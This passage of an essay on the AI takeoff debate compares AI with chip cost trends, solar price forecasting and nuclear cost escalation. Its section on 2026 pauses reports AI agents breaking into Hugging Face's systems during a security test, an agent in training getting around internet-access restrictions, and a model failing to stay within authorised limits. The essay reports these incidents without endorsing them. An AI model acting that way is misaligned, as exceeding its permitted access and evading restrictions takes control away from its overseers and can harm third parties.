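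Coyle and Hampton conclude that the decline in costs slowed only after the mid-2010s, but their own estimates for general-purpose processors also show a clear slowdown after 2005. They give their rates as base-10 logarithms, so their 9 per cent a year for these processors from 2005 to 2015 means that a dollar bought about 23 per cent more computation each year.

Whether GPUs kept the overall curve going depends on their share of the world's computing. If that share had grown to only 5 per cent by 2022, the combined cost would have halved every 16 years since 2015. If it had reached 50 per cent, the cost would have halved every 3.6 years. Progress almost stopped for people running old programs that do one thing at a time, but not for AI developers, because training a neural network consists largely of simple calculations that many processors can do side by side.

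### AI chips since 2023

The most recent figures are for chips built for AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, divides the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49 per cent a year after inflation (plausible range 36 to 66 per cent), doubling every 1.7 years. The longer trend is slower, with a doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

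The growth since 2023 was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. In late 2024, Blackwell's GB200 offered about 1.9 times as much computation per dollar as the H100, the earlier Nvidia chip that most buyers still chose. That gain equals about eleven years of progress at the rate of the previous eighteen months, which is enough for AI Impacts to call it a moderate jump. But it equals only a little over two years of progress if performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. The H100 had come out two years earlier, so the gain was an ordinary difference between two product generations rather than a jump.

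Prices can also create false jumps. Google's and Amazon's chips look several times better value than Nvidia's in these data. Because the two companies have them made mainly for their own use, Epoch AI counts what the companies pay manufacturers, whereas Nvidia's prices include a large profit.

These figures also rely on manufacturers' specified peak speeds, which are only a rough guide to useful work. A November 2026 headline on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The agent measure also accounts for memory and for communication between chips.

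Energy efficiency has improved somewhat more slowly than performance per dollar has since 2023. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that computations per joule double every two years. The organisation's 2026 overview repeats the 40 per cent figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, equivalent to only 29 per cent a year. In its example, Nvidia's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 (2020), a doubling every 2.5 years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that whole AI supercomputers became 34 per cent more energy-efficient each year, almost entirely because of better chips.

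AI chips have become faster partly by using less precise numbers, but this source of gains is nearly exhausted. Developers found that AI works well with lower precision, and halving the number of binary digits (bits) in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little room for further cuts. This may not slow the 49 per cent trend much, because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so lower precision alone adds little or nothing to measured performance.

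### An input to AI as well as a comparison

Smooth progress in chips would not guarantee smooth progress in AI, because AI also depends on other inputs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Cheaper computing accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest comes from spending on training, which has risen 3.5-fold a year. Spending can change much faster than chip technology. A few companies could double their budgets or run short of funds while performance per dollar stayed on trend.

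Better software also lets developers get more from the same chips. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has been falling by a factor of five to ten a year. Cheaper chips can explain only a small part of that fall, though some of the rest may come from competition between AI companies rather than better methods.

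New methods can change the pace of AI without any matching change in hardware. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, first appeared in September 2024 and run on the same chips as other models. Since then, the best score on the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability.

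Smooth hardware progress can support either side of the takeoff debate. If computing power is what limits AI, weaker versions of a very capable system will be affordable before the full version. At the recent rate, better chips alone make a given training run ten times cheaper every five to six years, which leaves plenty of time for the profitable precursors that Christiano expects. But if AI is limited by a missing idea, computing power will keep getting cheaper before anyone finds it. Whoever finds the idea can then use it at full scale almost immediately, and the resulting jump will be larger because chips steadily improved in the meantime.

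## Solar power: smooth costs and surprised forecasters

Christiano gave solar panels as an example of unsurprising progress. Their price has fallen at a fairly steady rate for decades, but many professional forecasters expected it to fall far more slowly. Comparing the forecasters' published projections with actual prices shows how well people predicted a smooth trend.

### Module prices since 1956

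The cost of solar power is usually measured as the cost of a module (a finished panel) per watt it generates in full sunlight. The figures for 1956 and 2013 come from *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). Those for 1980 to 2012 come from *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018). The latest come from *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency.

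| Year | Dollars per watt | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 1,910 | Price, in 2013 money |
| 1980 | 29.07 | Manufacturing cost, in 2015 money |
| 2001 | 4.08 | Manufacturing cost, in 2015 money |
| 2012 | 1.08 | Manufacturing cost, in 2015 money |
| 2013 | 0.82 | Price, in 2013 money |
| 2025 | 0.15 and 0.27 | Prices in Europe of high-efficiency and two-sided modules, in 2025 money |

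The cost of manufacturing solar modules fell by about 9 per cent a year from 1980 to 2001 and 11 per cent a year from 2001 to 2012, but progress paused during the second period. Modules contain purified silicon, and solar manufacturers had mostly used wafers (thin slices of silicon) that chip makers rejected. Around 2006 the solar industry began to need more silicon than the chip industry did. Silicon prices surged between 2005 and 2008, and modules became much more expensive than their trend implied. Silicon producers then built more capacity, and by 2012 silicon cost less than it had in 2001.

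A forecaster in 2008 could reasonably have thought that solar power had stopped improving. The rapid fall in prices that followed mostly made up for the improvement missed during the shortage, so it was not much of a jump in progress.

Solar came closest to a jump between 2022 and 2024, when module prices fell by about two-thirds as Chinese manufacturers competed to sell more panels than the world was buying. At the long-run rate of roughly 10 per cent a year, that fall would have taken over ten years, so prices ended up about eight years ahead of trend, short of AI Impacts' threshold of ten. Even eight is generous, because silicon had more than tripled in price from 2020 to 2022 and some of the fall only reversed that rise. Some manufacturers were also selling below cost, so their prices are a poor measure of progress in the technology.

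Module prices may now have stopped falling for a while. In the first quarter of 2026 they ranged from $0.07 for the cheapest type to $0.25 for two-sided modules. Dardour and colleagues report that prices for all types rose by 5 to 14 per cent that quarter, although their figures for two-sided modules show a small fall. Chinese factories had cut production, and silver, which is used in solar cells, had become more expensive.

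### Wright's law

*Wright's law* relates cost to the amount produced, not to the date. Unit cost falls by a fixed percentage, the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles:

c = c₀ · x^(−a)

Here c₀ is the starting cost, x is cumulative production as a multiple of its starting level, and a determines how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−a), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−a). The learning rate for solar modules has been about 20 per cent since the 1970s, so 2^(−a) is about 0.8 and a is about 0.32. A tenfold rise in cumulative production therefore cuts the cost to 10^(−0.32), or about 48 per cent, of its earlier level.

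When production grows exponentially, Wright's law looks just like Moore's law. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that the energy supplied by solar panels grew by an average of 44 per cent a year for 30 years. If cumulative production grew at that rate, a 20 per cent learning rate implies that costs fell by about 11 per cent a year, close to the 10 per cent that Farmer and Lafond measured from 1980. Data from such a period can't show whether time or production predicts costs better. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from the two laws and found that Wright's law did only slightly better, and that both usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

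The two laws predict different costs when growth slows, which may be happening now. The world installed a record 511 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, only 4 per cent more than in 2024. The total is now 2,392 gigawatts, so at this pace the next doubling will take almost five years. With a 20 per cent learning rate, costs should fall by less than 5 per cent a year, whereas if the old trend simply continues, they should keep falling by 10 per cent a year.

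The difference matters to anyone who wants to speed up progress. Under Wright's law, buying more panels brings the price down sooner, while under Moore's law it has no effect. But cheaper panels also sell better, so cost and production would move together even if production had no effect on cost. Way and colleagues use production because it is easy to measure and tends to rise along with research and other efforts that lower costs, and they do not claim that production itself lowers costs directly.

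Learning rates also depend on what one counts. For complete solar plants, Dardour and colleagues estimate 34 per cent worldwide, 15 per cent in Brazil and 49 per cent in Europe. Europe's higher rate is more likely to reflect imported panels, made cheaper by production elsewhere, than builders who learned three times as fast as Brazil's. A count of European capacity leaves out that production.

### Many causes behind one curve

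Most studies of falling costs look for correlations with production or research spending. Kavlak and colleagues instead wrote down an equation for the cost of a module and calculated how much each part of it had contributed. In simplified form:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (watts per module × share of output without faults)

More efficient modules turn more of the sunlight into electricity, so each module produces more watts. Thinner wafers reduce silicon costs, and bigger factories reduce the factory costs per module.

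Working out how much each improvement contributed is hard because their effects multiply. If efficiency doubles while the cost of making a module halves, the cost per watt falls by 75 per cent. Either change alone would have cut it by 50 per cent, so adding the separate effects would give 100 per cent. The researchers solve this by using the logarithm of each change, which makes the contributions add up to the real total.

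| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon per wafer area | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Fewer faulty products | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

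No single cause accounts for a quarter of the decline, and Kavlak and colleagues suggest that this may be why it was so steady. A rough calculation supports them. Efficiency, the largest cause, rose from 8 to 15.2 per cent between 1980 and 2012. If that whole gain had come at once, it would have cut the cost per watt by 47 per cent. That equals about six years of progress at the usual rate, which is too little for AI Impacts to count as a jump.

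The main cause of the fall in costs also changed, much as the components of computers did. A typical factory could make one megawatt of modules a year in 1980, 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012, and factory size went from a minor cause to the largest. This change is hard to see in the last column of the table because the column is in dollars. Costs fell by $25 a watt in the first period and only $3 in the second, although the second fall was still almost fourfold.

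These shares depend on how the researchers build the equation. Gregory Nemet's earlier study attributed 46 per cent of the cost decline from 1980 to 2001 to larger factories, compared with 8 per cent in the study by Kavlak and colleagues. Nemet treated all costs as dependent on factory size, while Kavlak and colleagues treat materials costs as independent of it. On his figures, the improvement came from far fewer sources.

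Kavlak and colleagues attribute 59 per cent of the decline in solar panel costs to research and development, 22 per cent to economies of scale and only 7 per cent to manufacturing experience. "Learning rate" is a misleading name because most of the saving didn't come from workers getting better at a repeated task. Kavlak and colleagues also estimate that about 60 per cent of the decline depended on policies that created demand, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity. The cost curve was smooth partly because governments kept paying for panels that could not yet compete.

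### How far to trust a trend line

Farmer and Lafond tested how well past costs predict future ones. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in y, and n is that year's random shock. Because y is a logarithm, a constant drift means a constant percentage fall each year. In a random walk, if the price ends a year higher than expected, the decline resumes from that higher price, so the shocks accumulate. A forecaster using an ordinary trend line would instead expect the price to return to the line.

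They tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available by then. They estimated the drift from the five most recent yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and compared them with what happened.

In the basic model, the average squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, made from m yearly changes, grows in proportion to

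τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the accumulating shocks and the second from misjudging the drift, which matters more the further ahead one forecasts. If the drift is estimated from five yearly changes, the typical error at 20 years is about nine times the error at one year. With 33 changes, the number available for solar modules, it is between five and six times.

Errors in the real data grew in roughly this pattern, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the basic model implied. Farmer and Lafond matched the data well by assuming that part of each year's shock carries over into the next year. They also found that costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than the longest forecasts predicted.

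For solar modules, their central forecast for 2030 works out at about $0.15 a watt in 2013 money. The forecast is very uncertain, even though the fall in solar costs is one of the steadiest trends in technology. The 95 per cent range runs from $0.02 to about $1.18, and they gave a 5 per cent chance that modules would cost at least as much as in 2013.

Enough time has passed for a rough check. The same calculation gives about $0.25 for 2025, or around $0.34 in 2025 dollars. The European prices of $0.15 and $0.27 are both lower, at least partly because of the recent glut, but they are well inside the expected range.

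However, the hindcasting makes trend extrapolation look more reliable than it was, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement over their whole recorded history, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would be dropped. The test is good evidence that technologies which keep improving do so at fairly predictable rates, but weaker evidence that a technology which has improved so far will continue to improve.

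### What the forecasters expected

Way and colleagues compared actual solar costs with projections from integrated assessment models, large simulations of the economy, energy and climate that inform international climate policy. Nine modelling teams had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6 per cent a year and were all below 6 per cent, but costs actually fell by 15 per cent a year.

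Over ten years, the average projection implied that costs would fall by 23 per cent, but they actually fell by about 80 per cent. Solar systems in 2020 therefore cost about a quarter of what the average projection implied. Assuming a fall of 10 per cent a year would have given a total fall of 65 per cent, which was still too low but much closer.

The modellers knew about Wright's law, and many used it, though they also set minimum costs and limited how fast solar power could spread. Without such limits, a model that accounts for panels getting cheaper as more are installed would project enormous numbers of them being built, faster than is possible in reality. But nobody knew where the limits should be. Real costs repeatedly fell below the assumed minimums, and all such limits make projections more pessimistic.

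The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body whose projections are among the most influential, made similar mistakes. Way and colleagues find that the agency and the modelling teams systematically overestimated the cost of solar power, wind power and batteries and underestimated how much people would install. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) also concludes that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies most important for replacing fossil fuels.

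Errors about cost and installations reinforce each other. Someone who expects high costs will expect few sales, and under Wright's law few sales keep costs high. Cautious forecasts also produce large errors when growth is exponential. If capacity grows by 44 per cent a year, a forecaster who expects annual installations to stay at their latest level will underestimate total capacity by more than half after five years.

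Still, modellers intend their projections to show what would follow from certain assumptions, not to forecast what will happen. The IEA and the modelling teams also did better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels. Wright's law had an advantage in the tests by Way and colleagues, who gave it the amount of solar power that was actually installed. A forecaster in 2010 would have had to guess that amount, which is one of the things the IEA got wrong. However, Way and colleagues cite one forecast from 2010, made with a simple version of Wright's law, that came far closer to the 2020 cost than any of the projections.

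People who extrapolate trends can also forecast too much growth, because successful technologies usually follow an S-shaped curve, in which growth eventually slows as the market fills up. Installed solar capacity grew by about 27 per cent in 2025, well below the earlier average of 44 per cent. A forecaster in 2024 who expected annual installations to stop growing would have been only about 4 per cent too low, although the same assumption had been badly wrong for decades.

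### Passing a competitor's price

A power company has little reason to buy solar electricity at twice the price of electricity from gas, and not much more reason at 1.2 times the price. Once solar is cheaper, the company may want to build little else. Sales can therefore stay low for decades and then rise abruptly, even if the cost falls by the same percentage every year. The lifetime cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell from $408 per megawatt-hour in 2010 to $44 in 2025. By then, more than 90 per cent of new large renewable projects, including wind, were cheaper than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative.

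Pakistan shows how quickly buyers can respond. It installed more solar power in one year than the United Kingdom or Poland had in total, according to REN21's *Renewables 2025 Global Status Report* (2025). The report links the worldwide surge that year to record-low module prices, helpful policies and cheaper installation.

World installations have grown more smoothly because the threshold varies from place to place with sunshine, wages, interest rates and the price of other fuels. Among large plants completed in 2025, the cheapest 5 per cent cost less than $383 per kilowatt and the most expensive 5 per cent cost more than $1,211. Costs falling by 10 per cent a year would take about eleven years to drop from the higher figure to the lower. If thresholds vary as widely, solar power will pass them over a decade or more. Solar panels were also sold for satellites and to subsidised customers long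 before solar power could compete on price.

Even when a technology's cost falls steadily, the date when it will become cheaper than a rival can be uncertain by more than a decade. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival technology that cost a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and whose price had no trend. At its usual rate of decline, solar should catch up in eleven years. If the rival's price never moves, their formula gives solar a 10 per cent chance of being cheaper in 2018, 50 per cent in 2024 and only about 72 per cent in 2030.

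### Applying the solar record to AI

The solar record suggests that extrapolating a trend can give better forecasts than asking experts, and that gradual progress can have sudden effects. How far the first point applies to AI depends on whether AI progress can be measured in a stable unit. Solar power has one, since a watt in 2025 is the same as a watt in 1956. Farmer and Lafond warn that many products do not. Their data include televisions, which improved so much that price alone misses much of the progress.

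AI is more like televisions. Its closest equivalent to dollars per watt is the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score, which Gundlach and colleagues found is falling by a factor of five to ten a year. Extending that trend can help predict when an existing ability will become cheap, but not when AI will first gain a new one, and much of the takeoff debate is about new abilities.

AI prices are also falling much faster than any in Farmer and Lafond's data, where the fastest-improving technologies were the least predictable. If their relationship between speed and uncertainty held for a fivefold fall each year, prices in a typical year would miss the trend by a factor of more than three. This figure is very rough because it extrapolates far beyond DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology they studied. But it is a reason not to expect forecasts of AI prices to be as accurate as those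 of solar prices.

Experts can also overestimate progress. Farmer and Lafond note that experts on American nuclear power for decades forecast costs about three times too low, so the solar record does not justify always expecting more progress than experts do. Solar modellers erred by assuming that the trend would soon hit a limit without good evidence for where the limit was. Someone who predicts that an AI trend is about to stop should therefore be able to name the obstacle.

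The point about competing prices carries over more easily, because customers can compare AI with human workers much as power companies compare solar with gas. A technology that is three times too expensive would need about eleven years to become competitive at solar's pace, but only about eight months if its price fell fivefold a year. At that rate, even if the price at which AI becomes worth buying varied a hundredfold between tasks, AI would pass the whole range in less than three years. This applies only to tasks that AI already does well enough. When a system makes too many mistakes to be useful, a lower price won't help much, and adoption has to wait for better quality.

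## Nuclear power: early success, then a stall

Nuclear power worked, spread quickly for about thirty years and then stalled. In most countries, reactors became more expensive as builders gained experience, unlike solar panels, which became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them. Nuclear power is therefore the usual precedent for people who think AI could slow down because society restrains it or because it runs into practical obstacles.

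Physicists in Chicago started the first reactor in December 1942, using a chain reaction in which each splitting atom sets off others. It produced almost no power. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its grid in 1954, Britain opened a larger station in 1956, and the United States followed in 1957. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, studied seven countries and found that costs fell rapidly and construction accelerated until the late 1960s and 1970s, when both trends reversed.

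Builders began work on more than 40 reactors in 1976, the busiest year, but on only nine in 2024, most of them in China. Reactors take years to build, so completions peaked later, with 33 joining the grid in each of 1984 and 1985. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from about 17.5 per cent in 1996 to about 9 per cent in 2024. Its output has stayed roughly level since the mid-2000s while total electricity use has kept growing. More than 400 reactors still operate in 32 countries, according to the Centre for Independent Studies, an Australian think tank.

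The stall was a change of rate, in the sense used for the other technologies, and planners did not expect it. Électricité de France (EDF), the French state utility, at first expected the country to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, supplied by 80 ordinary reactors and 20 fast breeders, which produce new fuel as they run. France used about 430 that year. It had built 58 ordinary reactors, and its one large breeder had failed commercially.

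### Why better fuel did not make electricity cheap

A kilogram of reactor fuel gives off more than 100,000 times as much heat as a kilogram of coal. Anyone who tracked energy per kilogram of fuel would have seen an enormous jump, but customers pay for electricity, and fuel is only one of its costs. If fuel makes up a share s of the cost of electricity and becomes g times cheaper, the total falls to

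1 − s + s/g

of its earlier level. Suppose that fuel accounts for half the cost of electricity from a coal plant. Making the fuel 100,000 times cheaper would then halve the cost of the electricity, and no further improvement in the fuel could do much more. The plant would still need turbines, generators and staff. A nuclear plant also needs a reactor, a thick containment building to hold in radioactive material after an accident, and several backup cooling systems, so the saving on fuel has to pay for much more construction.

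Free fuel would have cut the cost of France's civilian nuclear program by only about a quarter. *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) puts the total at up to 1,643 billion francs in 1998 money. Building the reactors, including interest, cost 480 billion, running and maintaining them cost 402 billion, and fuel cost 431 billion. The rest went on research and on provisions for waste and dismantling. Much of the fuel bill paid for processing the uranium, which costs money however much energy the uranium contains.

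France also built its nuclear plants cheaply by international standards. Where construction costs more, fuel makes up an even smaller share of the total cost. In *Nuclear Power in the Context of Climate Change*, Kemp and Van Doren (2022) blame high capital costs for nuclear power's historical failure to compete with fossil fuels.

### Rising costs in France

France should have been a good place for costs to fall. One utility ordered reactors in large batches, used proven American designs under licence from Westinghouse, and faced stable regulation and little effective opposition. Three-quarters of the programme's capacity joined the grid between 1980 and 1990.

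Grubler had no costs for individual reactors, only EDF's total construction spending in each year. He estimated the cost per kilowatt by sharing each year's spending among the reactors under construction, assuming that spending on a reactor rises to a peak partway through the work and then falls. He repeated the calculation with different assumptions and data, 24 versions in all. His later case study, *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (2012), gives these averages for each series of reactors:

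| Series | Reactors | Built | Average construction time, months | Cost per kilowatt, 1998 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 1971–79 | 63 | 4,900 |
| CP1 | 18 | 1974–85 | 65 | 5,500 |
| CP2 | 10 | 1976–87 | 67 | 6,500 |
| P4 | 8 | 1977–86 | 78 | 6,900 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1979–93 | 90 | 8,400 |
| N4 | 4 | 1984–99 | 126 | 13,300 |

The average N4 reactor cost about 2.7 times as much per kilowatt as the average CP0. In the 2009 study, Grubler compared the start and end of the programme and found a 3.5-fold rise, ranging from 3 to 4.2 across his 24 versions. Operating costs stayed flat.

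In 2012 the French national audit office, the Cour des Comptes, published construction costs for all 58 reactors. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) used them to check Grubler's estimates, which were about right for the early reactors but too high for the late ones. Costs rose by an average of 3.76 per cent a year in the audited figures, whereas the same calculation gave 8.97 per cent for Grubler's estimates. Grubler reported 5 to 6 per cent a year up to 1990, so the 8.97 per cent figure is useful mainly for this comparison. The most expensive pair of reactors in the audited data cost about twice as much per kilowatt as the cheapest.

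Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found that costs fell as EDF built more reactors of the same type. Neither experience with other types nor building larger reactors lowered costs. This suggests that EDF learned, but kept losing the benefit when it changed the design. The evidence is fairly weak, because the audit office reported costs only for pairs of reactors, which left 29 data points. Size, total experience and construction time also rose together, so no statistical method can separate their effects cleanly.

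Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, point out that the audited figures leave out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs and count only €13 billion of the €23 billion in interest that EDF reported. Grubler was defending his own estimates, but the objection is reasonable. Still, the missing costs make the rise look too small only if they belong disproportionately to the later reactors. The interest probably does, because those reactors took twice as long to build. It is hard to tell for the other €10 billion. Costs in France therefore at least doubled, and may have tripled.

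### The dispute over the wider record

Early studies of nuclear costs mostly covered France and the United States. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus tried to correct this in 2016 by collecting costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those ever built. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear research group where two of them worked, describes the United States as an outlier. Costs rose much more slowly in many other countries and fell steadily in South Korea, which started with imported reactors and had a single utility design, build and run its plants. The researchers concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive.

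Koomey and colleagues replied that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs had fallen in the modern era, and that its figures came from the utility and had not been independently audited. They also objected to including the early American demonstration plants, whose costs fell. Most of those plants produced tens of megawatts, so their costs are a poor guide to the costs of 1,000-megawatt reactors.

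Their main complaint was that Lovering and her co-authors used the *overnight cost*, which is what a plant would cost if it were built overnight and so incurred no interest. At an annual rate of 8 per cent, with spending spread evenly, interest adds about 22 per cent to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about 51 per cent if it takes ten. The overnight cost therefore leaves out much of the expense that delays add. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that financing would nearly double the cost of the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

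Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, answered that interest rates and financing arrangements differ so much between countries and decades that including them would hide any trend in the cost of construction itself. Overnight cost is better for judging whether builders are improving, while a utility deciding whether to order a reactor needs to know the total cost. On either measure, there is weak evidence from South Korea that costs can fall and good evidence from most of the other countries that they usually haven't. But the size of the increases varied widely between countries, which suggests that much depended on how each one built its reactors.

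### What went wrong in the United States

American costs rose most. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) studied 107 plants and found a learning rate of minus 115 per cent, meaning that each doubling of total capacity multiplied the cost per watt by 2.15, compared with about 0.8 for solar modules. As with solar, the link between capacity and cost is only a correlation.

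The researchers found that costs rose within each of the four standard designs that Americans built most, so the average did not rise only because utilities kept switching to more complicated designs. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Under industry guidelines, planners were supposed to expect costs to fall by about 6 per cent with each doubling.

To find the causes, the researchers split the cost of a plant into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987 for the same standard Westinghouse design. Indirect construction costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 per cent of the increase.

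They then examined the containment building in more detail, up to 2017. They attributed about 30 per cent of its cost increase to changes in design, and another 30 per cent to safety staff and procedures interrupting work. The remaining 40 per cent or so came from other losses of productivity, such as poor morale and missing materials. In one survey, workers on nuclear sites were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mainly because they were waiting for tools and materials, or because crews were in each other's way.

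These percentages depend on the researchers' judgement about what caused each change, and the containment building accounted for only 3 to 4 per cent of the whole plant's direct cost. The categories also overlap, because some of the design changes were for safety and a 1988 government cost report attributed the low morale partly to constantly changing requirements. Thirty per cent is therefore closer to a minimum than a full estimate of the effect of safety rules on this building.

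### Weighing the explanations

In the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, Ted Nordhaus blames regulation for the rise in American reactor costs, which he argues came in two steps, each after a major change in the rules. A court ruling in 1971 required much fuller environmental reviews, and licensing stopped for two years. Reactors completed under the new rules took more than two years longer to build and cost about 25 per cent more. The second step followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which released little radiation but led to hundreds of new requirements. Reactors under construction at the time and finished afterwards had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones.

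Many of these requirements applied to plants that were already partly built. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke calls such mid-construction changes the best-documented cause of the American cost increase. A rule that would add little to the cost of a plant still being designed can be very expensive if workers have to tear out finished pipes and concrete.

Regulation can't be the whole explanation. Costs also rose in France, where the rules were stable, and Grubler thinks safety improvements played only a small part there. (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque partly disagree, since they found that reactors with better safety records had cost more.) The American decline also began before the accident, since 40 per cent of the country's cancelled reactor projects had already been abandoned by then. And St. Lucie-2 in Florida, which was under construction when the accident happened, took only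 six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars.

Weak demand explains much of the fall in orders. In 1973 French planners forecast that the country would use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, about 75 per cent more than it did. EDF kept ordering five or six reactors a year through the late 1970s, ended up with too many, and then cut orders sharply. To keep skilled staff employed, it also slowed work already under way, which raised costs further.

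Lost experience matters more for recent projects than for the original stall. Costs rose in the 1970s and 1980s while both countries were building many reactors, a pattern Grubler calls "forgetting by doing". By the time Western companies tried to resume building in the 2000s, they had also lost expertise during the gap. By 2011 the expected cost per kilowatt of the new reactor at Flamanville, in Normandy, was almost three times that of France's previous reactor, and it kept rising.

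The size of reactors and the need to build them on site made all these problems worse. The Breakthrough Institute's *Apples to Apples to Atoms* compares them to airports and highways, which are also built one at a time. A solar factory that produces 1,000 megawatts of panels a year makes about four million 250-watt panels and can test an improvement on a few of them. France built 58 reactors in three decades, so the total doubled fewer than six times after the first, and it changed the design several times. A mistake, a new rule or a fall in demand could affect a project worth billions that was years from earning anything.

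The main causes of the stall differed by country. New rules probably contributed most in the United States, while design changes and excess capacity contributed most in France. In both countries, the result was usually that plants became more expensive and took longer to build, when utilities no longer needed as much new capacity.

### Can people choose to slow a technology?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues against the idea that valuable technologies are unstoppable. Nuclear energy is on her list of technologies whose research or use she guesses is "drastically slower than it could be" because of worries about safety or ethics. The list also includes human cloning, genetically modified food and vaccines for strep A, whose human trials American regulators banned from the 1970s to the 2000s even though the disease was killing 500,000 people a year. She concludes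 that economic pressure is weaker than people often assume, and that slowing AI would not be a radical departure from how society treats other technologies.

How well nuclear power supports Grace's argument depends on why reactors became expensive. If safety rules raised the cost, society gave up something valuable for the sake of caution. If reactors were bound to become expensive, utilities just stopped buying a poor product, which shows little about restraint. The first account fits Grace's argument best, and it comes from Ted Nordhaus, who wants looser rules. The evidence partly supports her, since regulation was a substantial cause but not the only one. Germany is a clearer example of restraint because it closed its last three working reactors in 2023 as a matter of policy, long after their owners had paid to build them.

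Much of the West almost stopped building reactors, but China kept going. That hardly matters to a country that just doesn't want reactors on its own territory. But if an AI system could do harm anywhere, a slowdown would have to include every developer capable of building one.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have recently shown some restraint of their own. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused most work on its most capable models in September, after an agent in training got around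 restrictions on its internet access. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions support Grace's claim that people can hold back a valuable technology. The companies were competing for customers and investment, but still stopped profitable work when they saw a specific danger. However, the pauses that have ended lasted only weeks, so they are poor evidence that anyone could sustain a slowdown for years. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, just over two weeks after it announced the first pause. Google announced a new leading model within days of the second pause. In February, as Semafor reported, Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a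 significant lead over its competitors.

An AI model withheld from release also differs from a reactor that nobody builds, because the model already exists and its developer may still be able to use it internally. Withholding it limits what the public can do with AI, but does not by itself limit how capable AI becomes, which is what the takeoff debate is about.

### Cost, speed and copying

Reactors and advanced AI both require huge investments, but an interruption does far more harm to a reactor project. A 1,000-megawatt plant at $8,000 per kilowatt costs $8 billion before interest, and a half-finished one produces no electricity. An AI company can save a partly trained model, use the chips for something else and continue later, so a pause is easier to accept but also easier to end. The nuclear industry lost suppliers and skilled workers over many years without orders, whereas pausing AI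 training for a few weeks does not cause such losses.

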